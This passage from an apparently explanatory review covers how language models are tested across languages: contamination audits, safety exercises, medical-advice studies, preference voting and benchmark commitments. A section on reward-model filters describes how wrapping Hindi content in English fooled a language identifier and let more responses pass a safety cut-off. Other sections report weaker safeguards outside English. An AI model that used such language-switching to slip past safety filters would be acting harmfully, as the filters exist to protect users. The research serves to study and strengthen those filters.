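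For their audit, the researchers tested seven recent models with a method called STAMP. A large language model wrote nine paraphrases of each test item, and they compared each tested model's results on the originals and the paraphrases. A model that has learned the skill should do about equally well on both. The researchers flagged a model in a given language when it did better on the originals by more than chance would explain.

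| Test | Task | Model-language pairs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | Recognising paraphrases | 67.9 |
| MGSM | Mathematics | 45.5 |
| AfriMGSM | Mathematics in African languages | 21.0 |
| INDICPARAM | Exam questions | 4.3 |
| Global MMLU | Exam questions | 1.7 |
| INCLUDE | Local exam questions | 1.0 |

The threshold allows a false alarm rate of up to 5 per cent, so the three lowest figures are not evidence of contamination. Uppadhyay and colleagues suggest that older and better-known tests are the most at risk. That would be a concern for XNLIeu, the Basque translation of XNLI, since earlier studies flagged seven of ten models on XNLI. The Spanish half of BASSE could have a related problem. Its articles come from a public dataset released in 2020, so the 2024 models may have been trained on them together with their subheads.

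Dhar and colleagues found that nearly half of MGSM's questions had shifted in difficulty. They attribute the shifts to translation, but memorisation would produce a similar pattern, because questions a model had memorised in English would look easier in English than in Swahili. Their study can't separate the two explanations.

#### Why detection is weaker in some languages

A low contamination rate in a low-resource language may only mean that the detector works badly in that language. STAMP depends on another model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning, and that model is likely to write worse Amharic than English. Poor paraphrases add noise, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

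Uppadhyay and colleagues also used the Data Contamination Quiz. GPT-4.1 rewrites a test item four times by swapping words for synonyms, and the tested model must pick out the original. A model that has never seen the item should succeed about 20 per cent of the time. The average success rate was 32.6 per cent on PAWS-X, 30.9 per cent on MGSM, and near or below chance on the other tests.

Models generally recognised more items in English. On AfriMGSM, they recognised 45.7 per cent of the English items and 15.3 per cent of the others. They may have seen fewer of the African-language items. But when GPT-4.1 rewrote the Amharic items, it changed only 5.8 per cent of the text on average, compared with 48.1 per cent for the English items in Global MMLU. When the four rewrites are nearly identical to the original, even a model that has seen the item can hardly tell which one is the original.

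The quiz also names the test in its instructions, which can affect the answers. The researchers gave models the same 100 mathematics problems twice and changed only the name, from AfriMGSM to MGSM. The recognition rate changed by 1 percentage point for one model and by 23 points for another.

The two methods can also disagree with older ones. Earlier checks for overlapping text flagged all seven models they covered on the translation test FLORES, while STAMP flagged 1.2 per cent of model-language pairs. Uppadhyay and colleagues recommend using several methods and checking each detector in each language. Only three of the 23 model releases in the audit reported contamination results, and none of the three included a check for leaks between languages.

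### A joint exercise by government institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, reports a joint test of AI safeguards in ten languages by government AI safety institutes and related offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The group gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the same kinds of request in each language, and people judged whether the responses were acceptable. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, with scores within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. On privacy, safeguards did worse in English than in other languages.

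The exercise had over 6,000 newly translated prompts, and the translations caused some of its main difficulties. Machine translation into Cantonese often produced Mandarin words or simplified characters, and a native speaker had to edit the text heavily. Some prompts mentioned Japanese media figures who are little known elsewhere. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, judged answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired at the start of 2016. The team found that a prompt about copying the poem no longer tested anything, and a better translation would not have fixed this.

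Models also tended to avoid a direct "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it would seem impolite. A program that counts explicit refusals would report fewer in these languages even if the models were equally cautious. The group mostly avoided this problem by rating whether each response was acceptable, and recorded refusals separately.

An LLM judge also rated the responses, and in six of the ten languages it disagreed with human raters in more than 5 per cent of cases.

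| Language | Judge and people disagreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Farsi | 8.9 |
| French | 8.3 |
| Japanese | 18.9 |
| Korean | 6.7 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6 |
| Telugu | 15.0 |

The judge most often went wrong when a response began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. It tended to accept such responses, while people rejected them.

Swahili is not in the table, although it has far less digital text than Japanese. Resource level alone therefore doesn't predict how reliable a judge will be. The figures aren't strictly comparable, however, because different institutes rated different languages, and most had few raters. Stricter raters in Japan could account for part of the Japanese figure. Vij and colleagues list the small number of raters as a limitation, along with the use of a single run in each language.

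Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, trying several judges and prompt wordings, asking people to review borderline cases, and having raters check one another's work. These steps would make ratings more reliable within a language. Some would also make the items less alike across languages, since a prompt rewritten for Kenyan readers is no longer the same item that French readers get. Vij and colleagues accept that exact equivalence is hard to achieve even when someone rewrites every prompt from scratch.

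### Kazakh, Mongolian and English

*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) uses human-translated versions of the same 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, with one answer sheet for all three. Twenty of the questions concern Kazakh or Mongolian culture, and the others test facts, reasoning and technical knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness.

Eight models averaged 90.7 per cent in English, 13.8 points higher than in Kazakh (76.9) and 16.7 points higher than in Mongolian (74.0). Results differed widely between models.

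| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 4.7 |

Aya Expanse often answered the Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language, and produced garbled Mongolian. Leaving that model out cuts the average gaps to about 6 and 8 points. For the five models in the top row, the gap was only 4 to 5 points, which is small for a test of 50 questions. Beibitkhan concludes that current models systematically underserve speakers of low-resource languages. The size of the Kazakh gap varies by model, so the results support this conclusion much more strongly for some models than for others.

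The scores give little support to Beibitkhan's further warning that models stay fluent while becoming less accurate. Accuracy was 13 points lower in Kazakh than in English, and fluency was 11 points lower, although fluency had a perfect 100 in English.

The grading has the weakness that Zhou and colleagues identified. If the judge is more lenient in Kazakh than in English, the true gap is larger than 13.8 points. One person ran the whole study, so nobody independently checked the grades. Having a second Kazakh or Mongolian speaker rate a few dozen answers per language would make the result much more convincing.

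### Tests not designed for comparing languages

Some test developers tell readers not to compare scores across languages. IndQA has 2,278 questions on Indian culture and daily life, written by experts from across India in 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI warns in *Introducing IndQA* (2025) that the questions differ between languages, so the results are not a language leaderboard. The company plans to use them to track improvement in a family of models over time.

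OpenAI made comparison still harder by keeping only questions that a majority of its own strongest models failed to answer acceptably. OpenAI notes that this could put its models at a disadvantage against competitors'. This selection probably also hides differences between languages. If a model is weak in Odia, it will fail even fairly easy Odia questions, and those will stay in the test. In a language it knows well, only very hard questions will remain. The model could then get similar scores in both languages despite being much better in one.

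*M-GATE* (2026) tests grammar and translation. Its grammar scores can show which model is best in Nepali, or how models' Nepali has improved, but not whether a model knows Nepali better than another language. To compare a model's ability across languages, *M-GATE* uses a round-trip task, in which the model translates the same source sentences into each language and back.

Round-trip translation can inflate scores, because a model that leaves an English word untranslated on the way out will usually get it right on the way back. This is a particular risk in medicine, where many terms are English or nearly so. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) checks whether high scores in low-resource languages come from English terms left in place.

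### When unequal scores weaken protection

Scores that are not comparable across languages can also reduce assurance directly. Developers use *reward models*, which score responses, to train chatbots and to filter out harmful answers by rejecting responses that score below a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues applied one cut-off to the same responses in 23 languages and found that the share accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points. More responses tended to be accepted in lower-resource languages.

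One reward model accepted 23 per cent of responses to safety prompts in English and 67 per cent in Ukrainian. One prompt asked the loaded question of why free speech leads to hate speech. An answer that agreed with the premise scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, while its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed. The model correctly preferred a better answer in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy was not affected.

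A separate cut-off for each language would help, but the filter would first have to identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a language identifier labelled 44 per cent of the prompts as English, and the share of responses accepted rose from 50 to 75 per cent. The experiment did not test a filter in public use, so it does not show that anyone received a harmful answer this way.

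### Harm to speakers of poorly tested languages

To show that missing tests harm people, a study would have to establish that a system fails in some language, that nobody had properly tested it in that language, that people relied on it, and that a test would have changed what its makers or users did. Researchers have good evidence of the failures, but nobody seems to have shown all four in a single case.

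#### Medical advice in Hausa

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that English tests can miss dangerous failures. The researchers wrote twelve questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early can produce drug-resistant disease.

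Five small models that run on ordinary computers without an internet connection, and one leading Gemini model, answered questions in English and Hausa. Two Hausa speakers independently rated the answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The Gemini model's score fell less, from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa.

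Anyone who tested the small models only in English would have judged them fairly competent. Testing only the strongest model in Hausa would have been misleading too, because many people with poor internet access can't use it. The study therefore shows that narrow evaluation can miss failures. It doesn't show harm to patients, since the cases were invented and no patient acted on the answers.

The estimate of how often the advice was harmful is uncertain. The first rater marked 38 per cent of the small models' Hausa answers as harmful, but the raters agreed poorly about harm (kappa 0.22). They disagreed mostly about unintelligible answers to emergencies, which one counted as harmful and the other didn't. After the researchers settled on a rule, the figure was 25 per cent. The raters had no clinical training, and one question was not a fair Hausa item because it used a Yoruba word for a herbal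 remedy. The difference between English and Hausa is much too large for these problems to explain.

#### Evidence from other languages

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used a Gemini model to rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers in 15,555 health conversations from the donated histories of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The model rated about one in five conversations high-risk, and more than half of the users in each country had received at least one high-risk answer. Common faults included unsafe advice on medicines and failure to refer people to a doctor.

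The results describe users in four countries, not speakers of particular languages, and people in all four also write to ChatGPT in English or Portuguese. Without a breakdown by language or a comparison group, the study can't show that people get worse advice in poorly tested languages. The ratings also measure risk, not health outcomes.

Direct comparisons between languages have produced mixed results. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compared three chatbots' answers in Arabic and English to questions about managing diabetes while fasting. Of 138 answers in each language, 19 in Arabic and 11 in English contained harmful advice or contradicted medical guidelines. The difference was not statistically significant, and the share of answers that fully agreed with the guidelines was almost the same in both languages.

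*Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports that the performance of GPT-4o and the medical model Meditron3 on 4,917 cases was similar across ten languages. This is good evidence that models don't fail simply because a language isn't English. But each of the ten languages makes up at least about 1 per cent of Common Crawl, compared with about 0.03 per cent for Basque, so the result is weak evidence about low-resource languages like Hausa.

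Studies with lower-resource languages generally find larger gaps. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that medical test scores differ markedly across languages and are lowest in low-resource ones. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* cites a study of hospital discharge instructions in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese, but made more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole. An error such as a wrong dose could seriously hurt a patient, but the cited finding concerns errors in the text, not injuries.

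#### Reported harm and argued causes

According to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, asylum applicants have had claims denied because of "inconsistencies" that AI translation introduced into their files. The group, which provides translators and helps people appeal such decisions, also reports nearly unintelligible translations of material on health insurance, abortion and domestic violence. Its account is valuable because it describes actual cases, but the group opposes the unsupervised use of these tools, so its cases are unlikely to be a representative sample.

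The group blames agencies for using machine translation without human checks. A lack of benchmarks may have contributed, because officials with no test results for Pashto or Kurdish have less reason to doubt the output. This is an inference, and agencies might have used the software anyway because it was cheap. Lopez Vera, in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, likewise argues that AI interpreting poses serious risks for speakers of low-resource languages, but this is a viewpoint article and does not measure how often patients are harmed.

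## Ways to test more languages

Writing exams, reference summaries and safety tests from scratch for each of the world's 7,000 languages would take more money and trained people than any project has, so researchers have tried cheaper ways to find out how well a model works in a language. Governments, companies and foundations have also begun promising more tests.

### Estimating ability from translation

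To translate a sentence, a model has to understand it and then write it well in another language, so its translations might be a good indication of what else it can do in that language. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 14 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

Each model translated English sentences into many languages, and the researchers scored the output against human translations using seven automatic metrics. The models also took nine multilingual tests. For each model, the researchers checked whether it did better on the tests in the languages it translated better. They measured this with Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when test scores rise in an exact straight line with translation scores and about 0 when there is no such trend.

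The study gives the most detail on Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Its median correlation was 0.91 when translations were scored with xCOMET, a version of COMET, 0.79 with BLEU, and 0.63 with a version of chrF. In the widest comparison, which covered 115 languages, Phi-4's translation scores correlated at 0.94 with its scores on the Belebele reading test.

The estimate worked much better for some tests than for others. The table gives Phi-4's median correlation for eight of the nine.

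| Test | What it tests | Median r |
|---|---|---|
| AfriMMLU | Exam questions in African languages | 0.92 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.87 |
| Belebele | Reading | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common false beliefs | 0.76 |
| MLQA | Finding an answer in a passage | 0.76 |
| AfriXNLI | Inference in African languages | 0.72 |
| MGSM | School mathematics | 0.72 |
| INCLUDE | Local exam questions | 0.62 |

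A correlation (r) of 0.62 is of little use for prediction. Suppose a model's scores on a test vary between languages with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing the average for every language would typically be wrong by 20 points. An estimate based on translation quality would typically be wrong by 20 × √(1 − r²), which is about 7 points if r is 0.94 and 16 points if r is 0.62. So the method is weakest for INCLUDE, the test that depends most on local knowledge.

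Some of the higher correlations may be partly due to factors other than ability. Belebele takes its passages from FLORES-200, one of the three collections that supplied the translation sentences, so the two scores partly rest on the same text. The study used machine-translated versions of HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. In a language that software translates badly, the questions may be garbled, which would lower a model's score even if it knew the language well. Issaka and colleagues also note that some correlations rest on as few as three languages, and that shared training data could explain part of the pattern. Both kinds of score presumably rise with the amount of training text in a language. If that is the main reason they correlate, a count of web text might predict the scores nearly as well.

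The method could mislead in Basque, for example. GPT-4 Turbo did very well on the Basque Belebele questions but much worse on the EusProficiency exam, and a check based on translation would probably have suggested that its Basque was fine. The correlations also compare languages within one model, so they can show which languages Phi-4 is weak in, but not whether it is better at Basque than a rival.

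The method is cheap only where somebody has already translated the sentences. The three collections together cover about 200 languages, so Issaka and colleagues are optimistic in suggesting that it could quickly assess thousands. Neural metrics may also score translations inaccurately in languages that were rare in their training data. The researchers recommend the method as a first check, followed by proper tests where they are most needed.

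### Asking speakers to vote

HiTZ, the Basque research centre, asked Basque speakers which answers they preferred from 21 systems. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, it trained 17 versions of a small Latxa model on different mixtures of Basque text and instructions, and one large version with 70 billion parameters. It compared these with the small Llama 3.1 model it had started from, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

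Participants gave their education and their level of Basque, then typed any request and received answers from two of the systems. They chose the better answer or declared a tie, once for content and once for language quality. If the two judgments conflicted, they also said which answer was better overall. In 14 days, about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes. The 21 systems make 210 possible pairs, so each pair got about 61 votes on average.

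The researchers turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength θ. The probability that people prefer system i to system j is

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

A program finds the strength θ for each system that makes the observed votes most likely. Two systems can be ranked even if few people compared them directly, because both were compared with the same other systems. The published score is 400 × θ + 1,000, with 1,000 as the average.

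| System | Overall | Content | Language | Average on nine Basque tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1188 | 1183 | 1093 | 81.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1153 | 1150 | 1082 | 85.5 |
| Latxa 70B | 1141 | 1127 | 1083 | 77.5 |
| A leading small Latxa | 1050 | 1047 | 1038 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 722 | 766 | 783 | 50.8 |

Latxa 70B came third overall. GPT-4o led it by 47 points, so by the formula people would prefer GPT-4o about 53 per cent of the time. The researchers also describe the scale as comparable with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 47-point lead means 57 per cent. The margin is narrow either way but larger than the statistical uncertainty, while Latxa's gap to Claude is within that uncertainty.

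The three systems tied on language quality. The votes support HiTZ's statement that Latxa reached the level of GPT models, but only for the quality of its Basque, not its answers overall. All three systems are now old, so the results give little evidence of how Latxa 3 compares with current closed models.

#### How the votes compared with the tests

The ranking by average score on the Basque tests agreed well with the ranking by votes, with a Spearman correlation above 0.8 for content, language and overall preference. Agreement was strongest for EusProficiency, EusTrivia, EusExams and the trivia test BertaQA, all written by people in Basque. Average scores on English tests correlated weakly with the votes, possibly by chance, and those on Spanish tests showed no correlation. A developer who wants to know which model Basque speakers will like should test the models in Basque, preferably with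 questions originally written in Basque.

The figure of 0.8 probably overstates the agreement, because many of the 21 systems were easy to tell apart, and some had seen hardly any Basque. Agreement was less reliable among stronger systems. Claude beat GPT-4o on all nine tests but lost to it in the vote. One improvement also barely showed in the test scores. A small model trained on Basque text, but with no extra instruction examples, scored 942 with voters. Adding examples in English and Basque raised that to 1,050, while its average on the full set of 14 Basque tests rose only from 62.7 to 64.2 per cent. Multiple-choice questions seem to be a poor measure of how well a model answers requests.

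#### What voting costs

Voting requires many participants but no answer key or reference texts. The team offered prizes for activity, which attracted people who clicked through as many comparisons as possible. The researchers banned those they identified through automatic checks and manual review. Most of the remaining participants had a university degree and spoke Basque natively or very well, so the scores reflect that group's preferences. Learners and speakers with less education may want different things from a chatbot.

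The team also had to keep 19 models running on 11 high-end processors for the two weeks. Testing a new model requires new votes. People can only judge the facts they know, so they may well prefer a confident answer with a wrong date to a correct but clumsy one.

### Letting speakers decide what to test

Participants in the Basque vote asked whatever came to mind. *Samiksha*, a test of health chatbots in India, instead starts from questions people already ask health organisations. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built it in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

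The researchers first interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health, most of which had already run a chatbot. From these interviews they drew up a list of topics, such as pregnancy, chronic illness and care of older relatives, and the qualities of a good answer. Fifteen native speakers, five per language, then wrote 810 questions that they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Some are questions that a translated medical exam would be unlikely to contain. One in Kannada asks whether papaya leaves help against dengue, and one in Malayalam repeats a friend's claim that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children.

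Samiksha has no reference answers because medical experts would have needed a lot of time to write them, and Hamna and colleagues thought many of the questions had no single right answer. Instead, native speakers rated each model answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded a voice note to explain each choice. They also compared three models' answers in pairs, ranking Alibaba's Qwen3 first, the Indian model Sarvam-M second and the largest Llama 3.1 last.

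The accuracy rating is the weak point because the raters were not clinicians and used general knowledge to judge whether an answer seemed trustworthy. They could tell that an answer was confusing or useless to a family with little money, but they might not notice a wrong dose. The Hausa study instead had speakers rate answers against national treatment guidelines. A health chatbot needs both kinds of check, because its answers must be correct and people must be able to follow them.

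The speakers earned 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each rating task, so the 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees, a little under $100. If each answer and each pair of answers received one rating, the ratings cost about 97,000 rupees, or roughly $1,100. These sums leave out the researchers' salaries, the cost of recruiting and training the speakers, and the time of the five organisations, which were unpaid. Hamna and colleagues kept the interviews short because such groups are willing to help but have little time.

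Using an LLM judge to save on human ratings did not work here, because the scores of two judges had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's scores. Each new model would therefore need new human ratings. The questions also differ between the three languages, so the scores aren't comparable across them.

Few benchmarks involve speakers to this extent. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that researchers made most of the datasets in their audit, while volunteers and paid members of the public made a small minority. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks described their annotators' backgrounds, and 17 gave any pay details.

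### Small tests written by specialists

Many languages have a dictionary but no online newspaper or exam board. Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl (2026), in *LLM Probe*, used a dictionary to build a test of Tigrinya, a Semitic language with nine to ten million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. They scanned a Tigrinya–English dictionary, corrected the text by hand, and added entries from printed dictionaries, teaching materials and community word lists. Linguists then labeled each entry with its part of speech and grammatical features such as gender and number.

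The resulting dataset has 7,234 pairs of words or short phrases. Two linguists labelled 500 of them independently and agreed closely, with kappa between 0.84 and 0.91. Agreement was far lower for most of the summary ratings in BASSE, because a summary's relevance is much more open to dispute than whether a noun is masculine.

The test asks a model to match English words with Tigrinya ones, name a word's part of speech, list its grammatical features and translate it. Small tests can easily go wrong, and the matching task is an example. Its prompt already contains the Tigrinya translation, so for a single word the model only has to copy the pair in the required format. Five of the eight models scored a perfect 1 and the other three scored below 0.01. These scores probably measure the ability to follow the format rather than knowledge of Tigrinya.

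The models' scores were much closer together on the other tasks, with 73 to 80 per cent correct on parts of speech. The researchers tested only small open-weight models, several of them years old, and the paper is inconsistent about which models were tested on which tasks. The word list may well remain useful after those results are out of date, since anyone can run it on a newer model. But it covers only single words and short phrases, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can explain a tenancy agreement in Tigrinya.

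Specialists can also write small tests for a single risk. For the Latxa study, HiTZ wrote 50 prompts in Basque and English on subjects such as drugs, self-harm and terrorism. Some were clearly unsafe, and others looked similar but were harmless. Three people checked the answers. Llama 3.1 70B gave unsafe answers to 20 per cent of the unsafe Basque prompts and 8 per cent of the English ones, while Latxa 70B did so for 4 per cent in each language.

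All the rates are multiples of 4, which suggests that the test used 25 unsafe prompts. The difference in Basque is then between five bad answers and one, which could be luck. The smallest Llama model gave fewer bad answers in Basque than the small Latxa model based on it (8 per cent against 24 per cent). The researchers found that the Llama model often misunderstood the request and gave an incoherent but harmless reply. Safety tests in low-resource languages therefore need to be paired with tests of ability, because a model can score well on safety by failing to understand the requests.

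### What institutions have promised

Arranz and colleagues describe Euskorpora as a way to collect Basque material from public institutions and private organisations, across dialects and subjects, and to train open models on it. The summary of their plan lists corpora, models and infrastructure compatible with the European Union's shared data system for languages, but no tests, and the plan does not require anyone to evaluate a model.

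Official documents and recorded speech could make testing easier by giving Basque researchers something to test on besides news from *Berria*. To avoid contamination, they would have to set some of this material aside before anyone trained a model on it.

Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, announced at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*. They promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems. Under the heading "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", they also promised to work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages and cultures.

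IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), the fullest account of the wording, describes the commitments as voluntary, with companies free to choose their tools and methods. It mentions no list of languages, no deadline and no duty to publish the scores. A company could probably meet the commitments by machine-translating one English test into Hindi, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had done only that or far more.

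The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the promise on languages a massive step forward but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to let independent researchers run their own tests without the threat of legal action. The signatories could show what they have done at the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

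The largest promise came in September 2026, when some 60 partners, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the World Bank, UNICEF and the African language research network Masakhane, signed the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. They aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The partners plan to build open language data, turn it into working tools, protect privacy and consent, and measure progress with benchmarks. They also say that somebody must make sure model developers use those benchmarks, which is more than the New Delhi signatories promised.

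The statement creates no enforceable duties. It invites partners to contribute whatever suits them and promises reports on progress. It also doesn't define what counts as being able to use a tool, so the partners' choice of benchmarks will largely decide whether they appear to have met the goal.

A goal counted in people also favours large languages. In Joshi's classification, classes 0 to 3 together have about 3.4 billion speakers, which may be the source of the coalition's number. The 47 languages in classes 2 and 3 account for 1.4 billion of them, while the 2,191 languages in class 0 account for 1.0 billion. The partners could reach much of their goal without testing anything in most of the world's languages, because small languages such as Basque would hardly affect the total.

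### Whether anyone uses the new tests

A new test changes little if developers don't run it, and developers have seldom reported results on natively written tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues' audit found no reported score for 93 per cent of the possible combinations of model release and multilingual dataset. They propose a standard form on which developers of new models would list the datasets they used in each language and the results of any contamination checks.

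INCLUDE, the set of local exams, is a partial exception, and it suggests that how researchers publish a test also matters. One download covers all of its languages, and a program can mark the answers. Convenience can't be the whole explanation, because AfroBench and IrokoBench also combine many languages. But both cover only Africa, and a developer with customers on every continent may prefer a single test that covers most continents.

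Tests that depend on human ratings are harder to run. A company can run EusExams in an afternoon, but to use Samiksha properly it has to find and pay speakers of three languages every time it tests a model. Outsiders can do some of this testing without waiting for developers, as the volunteer behind the Basque ranking EvalEU does with existing tests, but they need access to the model and money for the ratings.

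### Breadth or depth

Researchers disagree about how to use limited money and speakers' limited time. Those who favour breadth want the same cheap tests in as many languages as possible, even if the scores are rough. Issaka and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 benchmarks, which found that tens of millions of dollars were spent between 2021 and 2024, mostly on English and a few other well-resourced languages. They argue that the communities most in need of tests are the least able to pay for them, and that the field may gain more from finding measures that work across languages than from adding more tests.

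Those who favour depth doubt that the rough score measures the right thing. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that provides reproductive health information in Tagalog. They would test it on that subject, with questions that reflect the obstacles people face in the Philippines, because good general Tagalog does not guarantee good advice. They also point out that a health test translated from English might leave out tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that this approach makes tests less uniform and harder to repeat elsewhere, but think the field should accept that.

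The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Issaka and colleagues recommend translation only as a first check and nobody opposes cheap tests as such. A model that translates badly into Mongolian will probably do badly at most other tasks in Mongolian, and no expensive local test is needed to show that. A good translation score is much weaker evidence that a model works in a language, because the model can translate well and still know little about local law, illnesses or customs. A developer under pressure to release a model may stop testing after a good score, although that is when a local test would be most informative.

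Testing languages in depth is also slow. Samiksha took three organisations three months to cover one subject in three languages, each with tens of millions of speakers. At that pace, most languages would go untested for decades, and their speakers would meanwhile use the models with no evidence about the quality of the answers.
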